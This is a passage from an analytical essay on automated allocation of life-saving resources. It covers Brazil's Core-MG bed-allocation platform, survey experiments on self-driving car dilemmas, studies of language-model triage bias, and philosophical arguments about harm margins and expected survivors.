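The laboratory's research also includes a doctoral thesis in which Barreto used about 72,422 records of bed requests from the state of Rio Grande do Norte to predict patients' outcomes. Because the records came from another state, the thesis does not establish how accurate the scores in Minas Gerais are.

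The lawsuit concerns Rebeca Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist who went into a small hospital with complications from gallstones. Her family alleges that she died because of a five-day delay in moving her to intensive care. Her twin sister, who is also the family's lawyer, believes Molina's condition justified a score of 10, according to IBTimes UK, which cites interviews by the Brazilian outlet MG1. The system allegedly gave her 6.8 and did not accept a higher score because of the test results it received, so patients with scores of 6.9 or 8 went ahead of her.

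The sister also says that the doctors treating Molina lost the power to decide how ill she was. The state health department replies that transfers depend on finding a suitable bed and that Core-MG has not fundamentally changed how transfers work. The two accounts may be compatible if a doctor elsewhere made the final decision using the platform's score. To settle the question, a court would need to know what score Molina received, who could change it, and whether a suitable bed went to someone else during those five days.

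A state court had already suspended the platform's introduction in May 2026 on different grounds and ordered the government to reactivate SUSfácil, as Estado de Minas (2026) reported. Prosecutors had argued that the state replaced the old system too abruptly and could not transfer its data automatically. The judge agreed that the sudden change violated basic principles of public administration, but the reported ruling does not address whether the scores were accurate.

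In June, the city of Juiz de Fora sued the state, alleging that poor data transfer had made waiting lists harder to manage and that more than 700 patients had arrived outside the usual channels (*Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado*, 2026). At a state assembly hearing on 1 July, prosecutors, politicians and health workers described further faults. The government replied that the platform does not exclude patients and said it would make adjustments where necessary (*Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas*, 2026).

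In October 2022, under the old system, a woman with acute leukaemia was waiting at an urgent-care unit in Juiz de Fora when a judge ordered her transfer to a hospital within 24 hours. She died at the unit a week later. The state's appeal court held the state and the city liable for her death and awarded her four children 140,000 reais in total, although the defendants can still appeal, according to *Mulher morre esperando leito em UPA de JF e TJMG determina indenização* (2026). The defendants had blamed a shortage of beds and specialists. As this case shows, patients also died waiting before Core-MG, so a death on the new platform does not by itself show that the platform caused it.

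### What operating records can show

Operating records can show whether a system followed its rules, how long it took and what happened afterwards. For example, they can show that software destroyed a rocket before it crossed a limit, or that a hospital entered the wrong blood pressure. It is much harder to tell from them whether the rules led to fewer deaths.

A clean record may reflect a low risk or too few opportunities for harm. Wilde notes that no American space launch had ever caused a public casualty. If that record covered 1,000 launches, it would show with 95% confidence only that the risk of a casualty was no higher than about 0.003 per launch. Wilde describes a limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was no higher than that would take about 30,000 launches without a casualty.

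When software destroys a rocket, engineers can use the last tracking data to calculate where it would have fallen if its engines had stopped. They cannot observe what a damaged engine would have done next. Destroying a rocket that would have recovered on its own is a mistake, but the record may look the same as the record of a correct decision.

Comparing death totals before and after a change can also mislead. Agência Minas reported 36% fewer deaths under Core-MG than in the same period a year earlier under SUSfácil. Deaths would fall by 36%, from 1,000 to 640, if the number of patients fell from 10,000 to 6,400 and the death rate stayed at 10%. The severity of patients' illnesses and the number of available beds may also have changed. If many patients bypassed the platform, as Juiz de Fora alleges, the total might leave out some of their deaths.

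Patients with nearly equal scores offer a better comparison. A patient with a score of 6.8 is probably much like one with 6.9, so when only the second gets a bed, the difference in their outcomes is some evidence of the bed's effect. One pair is very weak evidence, but thousands could give a useful estimate for patients near the cut-off, provided that doctors do not adjust scores to move particular patients past it. Agência Minas says that Core-MG lets staff track patients' waiting times and the timing of transfer decisions. Researchers would also need the original scores, any changes to them, and the outcome for every patient, including those who died before a bed became available.

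## Experiments on how people and language models choose under risk

Operating records seldom show what would have happened if the system had chosen the other action. Experimenters can avoid this problem by stating the probabilities and asking people or language models to choose. The answers show how much a difference in expected survivors affects their choices, and whether describing the same options differently changes what they choose. They do not show which choice is right or how well a system could estimate the probabilities in a real emergency.

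### Staying in lane or swerving

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 participants in total. In the first, a car suddenly encounters a pedestrian in the road. It can brake and stay in its lane, or it can swerve, which spares the pedestrian but may kill a bystander.

According to Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, participants learned that the chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80% if the car stayed in its lane. The chance of hitting the bystander if it swerved was either 50% or unknown. When both risks are known, the expected deaths are easy to compare:

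| Chance of hitting the pedestrian if the car stays | Expected deaths if it stays | Expected deaths if it swerves | Option with fewer expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | Stay |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 | Swerve |

The share of participants who wanted the car to swerve rose with the risk to the pedestrian, so the probabilities influenced their choices. But when both risks were 50%, participants leaned towards staying in lane. Staying in lane does not increase the expected number of deaths in that case, so even someone who cared only about the number of deaths could use this preference to break the tie.

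When the bystander's risk was unknown, participants preferred an automated car to stay in its lane even if it had an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian. A tie-break does not explain this preference. If participants treated the unknown risk as 50%, staying would result in 0.3 more expected deaths than swerving. Staying would be safer only if the bystander's risk was above 80%. Meder and colleagues asked these participants to estimate that risk, because someone who thinks swerving is very dangerous and someone who dislikes unknown risks can make the same choice.

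Moral judgements and choices varied considerably with the stated probabilities but varied less when the probabilities were unknown. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see an emergency stop in lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise expected loss.

Participants also gave the lowest chance of hitting the pedestrian at which the car should swerve. Dividing this chance by the 50% risk to the bystander gives the margin they require. Someone who answers 75% requires an expected gain of 0.75 lives to accept an expected loss of 0.5, a margin of 1.5. The same person would leave the fans off in the tunnel, where the ratio of gain to loss is only 1.11.

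Some participants answered that the car should never swerve. The chance of hitting the pedestrian cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio of gain to loss in this scenario cannot exceed 2. "Never" therefore implies a margin of more than 2, but we can't tell from it whether the person would accept a ratio of 5 or refuse at every ratio. An experimenter could find out by lowering the bystander's risk or adding pedestrians.

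The default in this experiment includes braking, so it differs from doing nothing, which would let the car hit the pedestrian at full speed. People may prefer the default because drivers are expected to brake, because swerving brings a new person into danger, or both. In a tunnel where the fans normally start as soon as an alarm sounds, following the expected practice would favour starting them, while avoiding danger to new people would favour leaving them off.

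### Human and automated drivers

Participants held automated cars more strictly than human drivers to the default of staying in lane. Kahl reports that when the pedestrian's risk was 80% and the bystander's was unknown, participants preferred staying in lane only for automated cars. More participants also said "never swerve" about automated cars than about human drivers, and they generally judged staying in lane more morally acceptable for automated cars.

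One possible reason is people's beliefs about the technology. Meder and colleagues quote a self-driving car engineer who says the answer is almost always to "slam on the brakes", because the system has less uncertainty about what is directly ahead and controls the car more precisely when braking than when swerving. A participant who shares this view might assume that the true risk of swerving is higher than the stated 50%. Part of the apparent preference for the default would then be doubt about the estimate.

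Mistrust of machines may also contribute. In separate experiments with otherwise identical accidents, participants rated actions more highly when they spared more lives, whether a human or an automated vehicle was driving. Yet they always considered the human driver's action more justifiable than the same action by an automated vehicle. Giving the vehicle human characteristics reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

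Blame could also push designers towards the default. Kahl describes experiments by Awad and colleagues in which a human and a machine share control of a car, and one can override the other. If an override causes a crash, the vast majority of participants blame whoever intervened. If one driver makes a mistake and the other fails to correct it, manufacturers may escape some of the blame. Kahl suggests they might therefore make their safety systems more passive. In the tunnel, a manufacturer with this incentive would choose a high margin even if it believed starting the fans would save more people.

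### Judgements after harm has occurred

In their second experiment, Meder and colleagues told participants whether a collision had occurred after an automated car stayed in its lane or swerved. The chance of a collision was either 50% for both options or unknown for both. Participants judged the car's action much more harshly after a collision if it had swerved, but only slightly more harshly if it had stayed in its lane.

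When both risks are 50%, the car chooses with the same information and the same expected deaths whether or not it later hits someone, so a collision does not show that it chose worse. People who condemn the swerve only after a collision are therefore judging the outcome along with the decision. They may also believe, in hindsight, that the collision was more likely all along.

In *Moral Hindsight*, Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer found that knowing the outcome influenced judgements in moral dilemmas too. They used this effect to test whether people judge actions by their consequences or by duties or rules. Outcome knowledge matters more directly if people judge by consequences, since someone who judges an action only by whether it breaks a rule has no reason to change their mind after learning the side effects.

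Hindsight would be a constant problem for the tunnel system. If each person's survival is independent of the others', at least one person dies in about 98% of fires whether the fans are on or off. The chance of at least one death downstream is 95% with the fans on and 47% with them off. If the fans had been on, an inquiry would nearly always find someone who had died on the side that received the smoke, but it would be much harder to identify the people upstream who would have died without the fans.

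A designer who based the margin on public reactions after fires would therefore tend to set it higher than the public would prefer before a fire. A survey that gives people the probabilities but not the outcome avoids this bias, although people's answers may change once they see real victims.

### Numbers of lives and probabilities

The most famous experiments on self-driving cars vary the number of lives but leave out probability. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) reviews two of them. In one, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online studies in which a car either killed pedestrians or swerved and killed its own passengers. Participants approved more strongly of sacrificing the passengers as the number of pedestrians rose, in some versions up to 100. Approval fell when they imagined themselves or a relative in the car, and they were much less willing to buy a car that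 might sacrifice them.

The Moral Machine, an online experiment by Awad and colleagues, collected almost 40 million judgements from people in 233 countries and territories. It varied nine features of a crash, including the number of victims and their ages. People strongly preferred to save more lives, but the consequences of every choice were certain, so the experiment did not measure how people weigh saving more lives against a lower probability of success.

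The manoeuvre least likely to kill anyone is not always the one with the fewest expected deaths. Suppose one manoeuvre has a one-in-two chance of killing one person, while another has a one-in-three chance of killing two. A car designed to minimise the chance of a fatal collision would take the second, whereas one designed to minimise expected deaths would take the first, because 1/2 × 1 = 0.50 is less than 1/3 × 2 = 0.67.

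Krügel and Matthias Uhl tested how people make this trade-off. One project added explicit risks to dilemmas like those in the earlier experiments, and another studied ordinary driving. In both, participants considered how severe a collision would be as well as how likely it was, so a car that only tried to avoid collisions would not match their preferences.

For the project on ordinary driving, a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany chose the position of a self-driving car between two other road users. They could move it sideways in 99 small steps. The chance of a collision was always very small, but any collision would kill everyone involved. The overall chance was lowest when the car was in the middle. Moving towards one side made a collision there more likely and one on the other side less likely.

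Each participant saw one of 29 situations. The number of people in each neighbouring car varied, and in some situations the participant was a passenger in the self-driving car. When the neighbouring cars carried equal numbers, participants placed the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. Otherwise they moved it closer to the car with fewer people, accepting more danger for the smaller group to reduce the danger to the larger one. They moved it further as the difference grew.

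The arithmetic can be illustrated with invented risks. Suppose an empty self-driving car is between a car with one person on the left and a car with four on the right. In the middle, it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each. Moving left doubles the risk on the left and halves the risk on the right:

| Position | Collisions per million trips | Expected deaths per million trips |
|---|---|---|
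| Middle | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 5 |
| Further left | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 |

Moving left causes 25% more collisions but 20% fewer deaths. If a move always multiplies one risk by f and divides the other by f, expected deaths per million trips are f + 4/f. This is lowest when f = 2, so moving further left than that would increase deaths again.

In this example, the participants moved the car in the direction that saves lives, but not necessarily by the right amount, which depends on how quickly the risks change with distance. Someone who takes the number of people into account could still move the car only half as far as needed to minimise expected deaths.

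Participants chose similar positions whether or not they imagined themselves in the car. The researchers found no significant difference when the neighbouring cars carried the same numbers of people, or when they matched the total number of deaths instead. Minimising expected deaths would keep the car nearer the middle when it has a passenger. The passenger would die in a collision on either side, so counting that death changes the calculation in the example to 2f + 5/f, which is lowest when f is about 1.6. The survey was probably not precise enough to tell whether participants counted the passenger.

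Participants may have accepted risk to themselves because the risk was tiny and the choice was hypothetical. They seem to have understood the risk, since in a follow-up with 108 people from the original sample, 92% correctly answered that the middle position gave their own car the lowest chance of a collision. But participants lost nothing by choosing a more dangerous position, and the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with money at stake.

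The type of road user made little difference. With one person on each side, participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car driver, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). A collision would have killed either of them, so greater vulnerability cannot explain any extra room for the cyclist. A possible explanation is that cyclists impose less risk on others.

### Using people's preferences in a design

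Krügel argues that people on the road should have a say in how automated cars distribute risks, because they bear those risks. He reviews objections from several philosophers who disagree that surveys are a suitable way to find out what people want. Nyholm points out that a survey collects preferences without the arguments for them. Lundgren adds that some preferences, such as racist ones, are unethical and should not guide a machine.

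Preferences also differ between countries. In the Moral Machine, the preference for saving younger people was weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group of mainly Central and South American ones. A tunnel designer who copied local preferences might weigh the same passenger's life differently in different countries. Krügel also reports the objection that most participants had little experience with automated vehicles, so their views may change as they get used to the technology.

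Other critics object to the scenarios. Himmelreich argues that a car with enough control to choose between victims would probably have enough control to avoid the accident. This objection is less relevant to the tunnel, where the fans can move smoke even when nobody can put out the fire. A more relevant objection is that simple dilemmas offer only two options and ignore uncertainty. The experiments with stated risks partly address this, but a stated risk of 50% is still much more certain than any estimate a tunnel system would have.

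Suppose a participant learns that starting the fans would raise expected survivors from 12.4 to 12.6 and decides to start them. If the estimates have the shared errors described earlier, there is only a 57% chance that the fans save lives overall. After learning this, the participant might prefer to wait, without valuing the lives on either side any differently. To measure that reaction, an experiment would need to vary the reliability of the estimates independently of the estimates themselves. Surveys cannot determine whether a preference for the default is morally justified.

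### Language models in moral dilemmas

Researchers can run the same kinds of experiment on language models, and can also retrain a model to see whether its choices change. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with two versions they had trained further on simple economic games. They trained one version to maximise its own payoff, and the other to also consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

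Both retrained versions consistently endorsed saving more lives in dilemmas about self-driving cars, but they differed on whether to buy such a car. The self-interested version's willingness to buy one fell when family members would be at risk, while the moral version's preference did not depend on who the passengers were. The original GPT-4o consistently favoured other people over itself. Training on games unrelated to traffic therefore changed the models' answers about cars, so it is risky to assume that a model's moral choices will stay the same after an update.

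Always favouring the larger group can fail to maximise expected survivors. In the tunnel, a model that followed this rule would start the fans for the ten people upstream even if the fans raised each upstream person's survival probability by only 0.10, for an expected gain of 1.0 survivors, and reduced expected survivors downstream by 1.8. A dilemma in which every outcome is certain cannot reveal this mistake.

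A researcher could separate the two rules by changing the survival probabilities in the tunnel while keeping the groups the same. If the downstream survival probability with the fans on falls from 0.60 to 0.55, a model that maximises expected survivors should switch from starting the fans to leaving them off. The researcher could also describe the fans as already running, without changing the probabilities. A model that then leaves the fans on, but would not have started them, favours inaction. Replacing "60% survive" with "40% die" would test whether the wording affects the model's choice.

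There are reasons to expect some models to fail such tests. Lu and colleagues cite work by Horton in which GPT-3, a much older model, reproduced the human bias towards the status quo and changed its choices systematically when the prompt changed. They also cite a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues that found models' economic preferences sensitive to framing. None of this work involved decisions about survival, so it can help identify which biases to test for but not how large they would be in such decisions.

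### Language models that rank emergency patients

Medical triage tests are closer to a real emergency because the model has to judge the danger from a description instead of receiving a probability. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment with records from emergency departments at two American hospitals. The researchers paired patients whose conditions seemed similarly severe on arrival. Three open-source models then predicted which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. Given only neutral clinical information, all three did well above chance.

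The researchers then added details such as age, psychiatric history or frequent visits to the emergency department. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Depending on the model and hospital, describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The effect was usually smaller, but the frequent-visitor label caused some harm in every combination of model and hospital.

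Wording also appeared to matter. Stigmatising descriptions caused more harmful changes than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, some of the descriptions also differed in content. One neutral version was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", and its counterpart was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which a doctor would reasonably treat as a different medical fact. The difference therefore reflects both information and wording, although it was still a mistake to give less priority to a patient who was about to get worse.

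Adding race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harmful changes. Alexander notes that the models compared two patients at a time rather than ranking a full waiting room, and that results varied greatly between models. The first author, Philip Jarrett, recommends testing each tool against real patient outcomes before use. As in the cancer clinic, though, a model that passed could still prioritize patients who would gain less from priority.

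*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found larger effects of gender. It had five language models rate patients on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (least urgent), and then changed only the patient's gender. All five models changed their ratings more often than the 5% that the researchers had allowed in advance for random variation.

DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in 12.0% of cases, and the changes disadvantaged women 2.15 times as often as men, or about eight changes against women and four against men per 100 patients. Random variation could produce changes in both directions, but it would not favour one gender so consistently. Gemini-3-Flash had a weaker bias in the same direction, with a ratio of 1.34, while one of the other models had a slight bias the other way.

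All five models also gave the most urgent rating far too rarely. Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate, gave it to 1.6% of patients when the correct figure was 16.8%. It rated 78% of the patients who needed resuscitation one level too low. More than 82% of every model's ratings were within one level of the correct one, but an error of one level can be serious for a patient who has stopped breathing.

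The reference ratings in *EQUITRIAGE* came from human triage, so the test measures agreement with people rather than survival. A separate evaluation with real emergency cases also found mostly moderate or poor agreement. Leading a model through a structured set of steps gave the best result, and this mattered more than the model's size or design. Most models were overconfident, with an average gap of about 10 to 36 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy. Repeated runs produced substantially different answers in 23% of cases.

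Such instability is especially important when the net difference is small. If a model recommends starting the fans on one run and leaving them off on the next, for the same fire, its recommendation is partly random. Running the model several times would reveal this, but it would take some time and would not reveal a bias that affects every run, such as the tendency to underrate the most serious cases.

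Language models can also respond too strongly to what other people say about a patient. NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* reports that Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's health tool, which gives advice to the public. They wrote 60 medical cases and presented each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The tool recognised many classic emergencies, such as strokes, but underestimated the urgency in 52% of emergency cases. In some of these, it advised people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

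When friends or relatives played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high. If 10% of such cases would otherwise have received less urgent advice, this would raise the share to about 57%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 80% for the same starting point. The study found no significant effect of race or gender but could not rule out effects large enough to matter. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect typical use of the tool and that the company continually updates the model.

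These delays in care occurred because the tool often underestimated how urgent a case was, not because of a preference for inaction. Lowering its threshold for action would send more people to hospital without making it better at identifying who needs to go.

A tunnel system that used a language model to interpret emergency calls could make similar mistakes. If one calm caller downstream said the smoke was not too bad, the model might raise its survival estimate for all six people there, and the six estimates would share the same error.

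## Arguments about when more expected survivors is enough

Experiments on swerving suggest that many people prefer the default even when it leads to more deaths, but surveys cannot show whether this preference is right. Philosophers disagree about whether the gain of 0.2 expected survivors in the tunnel case justifies sending smoke towards six people. German law rules out some of the answers a designer might give.

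### Maximising expected survivors

The simplest rule is to choose the action with more expected survivors, however small the difference. In the tunnel, this rule starts the fans.

The argument for choosing the action with the most expected survivors starts from the premise that every death is equally bad. If so, two deaths are worse than one, and a 20% chance of saving somebody is worth twice as much as a 10% chance. Rejecting the rule means accepting more deaths in the long run, because leaving the fans off in 100 identical fires would lead to about 20 more deaths than turning them on. Requiring a minimum gain has the same drawback. A system that acted only for a gain of at least 0.5 expected survivors would fail to save people it could have saved in fires with smaller gains.

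Uncertainty alone is not a reason to abandon the rule. With shared errors, there is only a 57% chance that the fans save lives overall, but if the estimated gain of 0.2 is as likely to be too low as too high, it is still the best guess. Someone who leaves the fans off because the true gain might be smaller needs to explain why the possibility of a larger gain does not count equally in favour of starting them.

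The main objection is that the rule ignores who bears the loss. The six people downstream were fairly safe, and they may reasonably object to facing four times the risk of death for the sake of strangers.

### Consent before the fire

One answer is that they would have agreed to the rule before the fire. If each of the 16 people is equally likely to be in any of the 16 positions, everyone's chance of survival is 12.4 / 16 = 0.775 with the fans off and 12.6 / 16 = 0.7875 with them on. Starting the fans is in everyone's interest until they learn which side they are on. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning in the 1950s to argue that an impartial person would maximise average welfare.

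Other people in the same state of ignorance might choose differently. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, but he thought they would try to make the worst position as good as possible. In the tunnel, the worst position has a survival probability of 0.70 with the fans off and 0.60 with them on, so this reasoning favours leaving them off. Rawls intended it for the basic institutions of a society, and it is hard to accept in an emergency because it would leave the fans off even if a thousand people were upstream instead of ten.

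The argument from consent has more trouble when people can predict which side they will be on. Suppose the tunnel connects a town to a village, and the fans always blow from the town end towards the village end. When a fire blocks the road, drivers who entered from the town are stuck upstream and drivers who entered from the village are stuck downstream. If q is a person's chance of being upstream, starting the fans changes that person's chance of survival by

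0.20q − 0.30(1 − q) = 0.50q − 0.30

This is positive only if q is above 0.60. The average q for the 16 people is 10 / 16 = 0.625, so the rule benefits everyone only if nobody's q is much below average. A commuter who uses the tunnel equally often in both directions loses 0.05. A villager who drives into town through the tunnel and always returns by another road loses the full 0.30.

The villager knows where she lives, and the rule is against her interests. A defender of the rule could ask her to imagine not knowing, but this argument depends on a duty to be impartial, which she disputes. A better reply is that the rule would apply to many systems besides this tunnel, so someone who loses here might gain elsewhere, for example from a self-driving car that follows the same rule. Whether everyone gains overall depends on how the risks are distributed, and people who are often in the smaller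 group may lose repeatedly.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000 to the same degree. They argue that we would feel quite differently about a policy if the 1,000 all came from one identifiable population than if they were selected by chance. The expected number of survivors cannot distinguish between the two policies.

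### The case for a margin

Many philosophers hold that it is worse to endanger people than to fail to save them. In a well-known example, five hospital patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man, whom Beckers and colleagues call Billy, could supply all five. Killing Billy would save the patients, yet almost everyone thinks it would be wrong. If more survivors were always enough to justify an action, the hospital ought to kill him.

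The tunnel differs from Billy's case in two ways. Billy is certain to die, while each person downstream still has a 0.60 chance of survival. The transplants also require using Billy's body, whereas the fans would help the people upstream just as much if nobody were downstream. Many people who would never kill Billy accept turning a runaway trolley away from five people towards one. Billy's case is therefore good evidence that the number of survivors is not all that matters, but weak evidence that the fans should stay off.

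A margin is a compromise between a complete ban and simple addition, because a large enough gain can still outweigh the deaths the system would cause. In the tunnel, the system could not start the fans under any margin above about 1.11.

Some evidence from medicine supports giving extra weight to harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss an example by Richens, Beard and Thompson about a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, yet Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically favour the first. They attribute this to the first treatment never harming anyone compared with no treatment, while the second kills some patients who would have recovered without it, 10% of all those treated. But because the survival rates are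 equal, this preference is compatible with a margin barely above 1.

Richens and colleagues also propose a formula that turns this extra weight into a number. Instead of maximising expected utility U, the decision-maker maximises

U − λh

where h is the expected harm compared with the default action and λ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. If utility is the number of survivors and the only people the fans harm are the 1.8 expected victims downstream, starting the fans scores 12.6 − 1.8λ and leaving them off scores 12.4. The system should start them if λ is below about 0.11. In general, the gain must exceed 1 + λ times the loss, so choosing a margin of 1.5 is the same as setting λ to 0.5.

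### The size of the margin

Arguing that the margin should be above 1 is much easier than defending a particular value. The tunnel system can start the fans with a margin of 1.1 but not 1.2, and no obvious moral principle favours either value.

Examples conflict on how large the margin should be. If a margin is to explain why someone would not kill Billy to save five people, it must be above 5. But the fans could gain at most 3.0 expected survivors upstream, by raising everyone's survival probability from 0.70 to 1. That is only 1.67 times the loss of 1.8 downstream, so a margin of 5 would forbid starting the fans even if they were sure to save all ten people upstream. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs a lower margin and another explanation for the transplant case, such as the use of Billy's body.

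Another way to test a margin is to calculate how many lives could be lost by using it. If an action has an expected loss of 1.8 lives, a margin of 1.5 can make the system reject it even when it would save up to 0.9 more people overall. With a margin of 1.2, the figure is 0.36. People may find it easier to judge whether these numbers are acceptable than to choose a ratio in the abstract.

A margin also makes the outcome depend on the default. With a margin of 1.5, the fans stay off if they were off when the fire started and stay on if they were already running, so the same fire has 12.4 expected survivors in one case and 12.6 in the other. Defenders of the margin can reply that a system is less responsible for the result if it changes nothing. This argument is more convincing for a bystander than for a safety system whose designer chose the ventilation settings for both normal traffic and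 fires.

Comparing individuals one at a time gives a reason to leave the fans off, or to switch them off if they are already running, so it does not depend on the default. Each person downstream would lose 0.30 in survival probability if the fans ran, while each person upstream would lose only 0.20 if they did not, so each person downstream has the stronger complaint. But this reasoning has the same problem as Rawls's, because adding more people upstream would never change the answer.

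A designer does not need to settle the exact margin for every fire. If the ratio of gain to loss is 10, people who favour margins of 1, 1.5 and 5 all agree that the system should act. The disagreement matters most in fires like the one in the example, where the estimates are often too uncertain to show which side of the margin the true ratio is on. (The margin also affects when a pause is worthwhile, since it changes how much the system would have to learn before acting.)

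### Risks that are acceptable one at a time

Some moral theories forbid certain acts absolutely, such as intentionally killing an innocent person. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) questioned whether such theories can handle risk. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows for sure whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, shooting him may be justified as defence against an attacker. Otherwise, it may break the absolute rule.

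One response is to set a threshold, so that shooting is permissible as long as the chance that the skier is innocent is, say, no more than 5%. Now imagine two skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people and each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. It is permissible to shoot either of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, so it is forbidden to shoot both, even though someone who does so acts permissibly in each case.

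This problem matters in practice because an automated system makes many such decisions. Suppose a designer may not start the fans if there is more than a 10% chance of killing somebody, and a gentle airflow raises the risk of death by one percentage point for each of the six people downstream. If those risks are independent, the chance of killing at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9%, which is allowed. Over 100 such fires, with 600 people downstream, the chance is 99.8%. Each use of the fans is permissible, but installing the system seems to be forbidden, even though it only starts the fans in those fires. An absolute cap on harm per launch, such as the FAA's, raises the same question when there are many launches.

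The title of *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) suggests one solution. If the rule protects each individual separately, there is no reason to combine the chance of killing one person with the chance of killing another. Each of the 600 people faces an added risk of 1%, and if that is acceptable for one of them, it is acceptable for all. The drawback is that the total no longer matters, although the airflow would kill about six people. This solution also does not support starting the fans at full power, which adds a risk of 30% for each person downstream.

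*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses a related proposal to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. This would make absolute rules compatible with ordinary activities such as driving, which always carry some risk of killing somebody. But it has the same problem with accumulating risk, because a system that ignores a 1% chance of a death 600 times ignores about six deaths.

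A margin based on the ratio of gain to loss does not have this problem. If two actions each gain at least 1.5 times what they lose, the two together do too. But a margin can create the opposite problem by forbidding two actions that would together benefit both groups. Suppose one control gains 2.0 expected survivors upstream and loses 1.8 downstream, while a second gains 2.0 downstream and loses 1.8 upstream. A margin of 1.5 forbids each of them. If their effects simply add up, using both would gain 0.2 expected survivors on each side.

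The system can avoid this mistake by considering combinations of actions. The same reasoning applies to a rule that covers many fires. If drivers are equally likely to be in any position, a rule of starting the fans gives everyone a better chance of survival, as estimated before a fire. But once people's positions are known, a margin of 1.5 would forbid starting the fans in each fire. The designer has to decide whether the margin applies to each fire or to the rule as a whole.

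### Measuring harm against a default

Beckers and colleagues define harm in a way that allows the default to be something other than the result of doing nothing. They compare the outcome of an action with the outcome of an alternative, but they count a shortfall only up to a default level of utility. If the action caused the outcome, the harm to one person is

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is the person's utility under the action, u′ is their utility under the alternative and d is the default. For example, if a 20% tip is customary in a restaurant, a customer who leaves 20% does not harm the waiter, even if she could afford 30%.

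Minimising harm can lead to a different choice from maximising expected utility. In one of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery would cure the patient (utility 1) but carries a 10% risk of death (utility 0). Surgery has the higher expected utility, at 0.9. Minimising harm also favours surgery if harm is measured against a default of full health. But if the patient has become used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so minimising harm favours continuing the medication.

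The choice of default matters just as much in the tunnel. For simplicity, let each person's utility be their survival probability:

| Default survival probability | Total harm, fans off | Total harm, fans on | Less harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 10 × 0.20 = 2.0 | 6 × 0.30 = 1.8 | On |
| 0.80 for everyone | 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 | 6 × 0.20 = 1.2 | Off |
| Each person's probability with the fans off | 0 | 6 × 0.30 = 1.8 | Off |

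In the first row, minimising harm gives the same answer as maximising expected survivors. In the second row, a survival probability of 0.80 counts as good enough, so raising the upstream group from 0.80 to 0.90 has no value. The answer changes when the common default is 0.85. There is no obvious way to show that the right standard is 0.80 rather than 0.90.

In the last row, leaving the fans off never harms anybody, however many people are upstream. Beckers and colleagues object to a similar result in the medical example. If the default is no treatment, a doctor does no harm by treating nobody, which they think contradicts established medical practice. With survival as the default instead, they calculate that the first treatment harms 16% of patients and the second 20%. The 16% are patients who die after the first treatment but would have survived with the second.

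They also suggest a penalty for policies that harm one identifiable group much more than average. The designer lists the groups in advance and chooses the size of the penalty and a limit on how far a group's average harm can exceed the overall average before the penalty applies. With a default of 1, starting the fans causes an average harm of 0.30 downstream, compared with 0.11 across all 16 people, an excess of 0.19. Leaving them off causes an average harm of 0.20 upstream, compared with 0.125 overall, an excess of 0.075. If the limit is 0.10, only starting the fans incurs the penalty, and a penalty of more than 0.2 reverses the choice. If the limit is 0.05, both options incur the penalty, so the fans should start. The method makes a concern about fairness explicit, but it replaces the margin, which is hard to justify, with two numbers that are also hard to justify.

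### Equal and weighted lotteries

In his 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek rejected the idea that saving more people is better simply because there are more of them. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth, and said he would toss a coin. He argued that no one in the larger group suffers the loss of five lives, since each person stands to lose only their own. A coin toss, in his view, shows equal concern for all six people by giving each an equal chance of survival.

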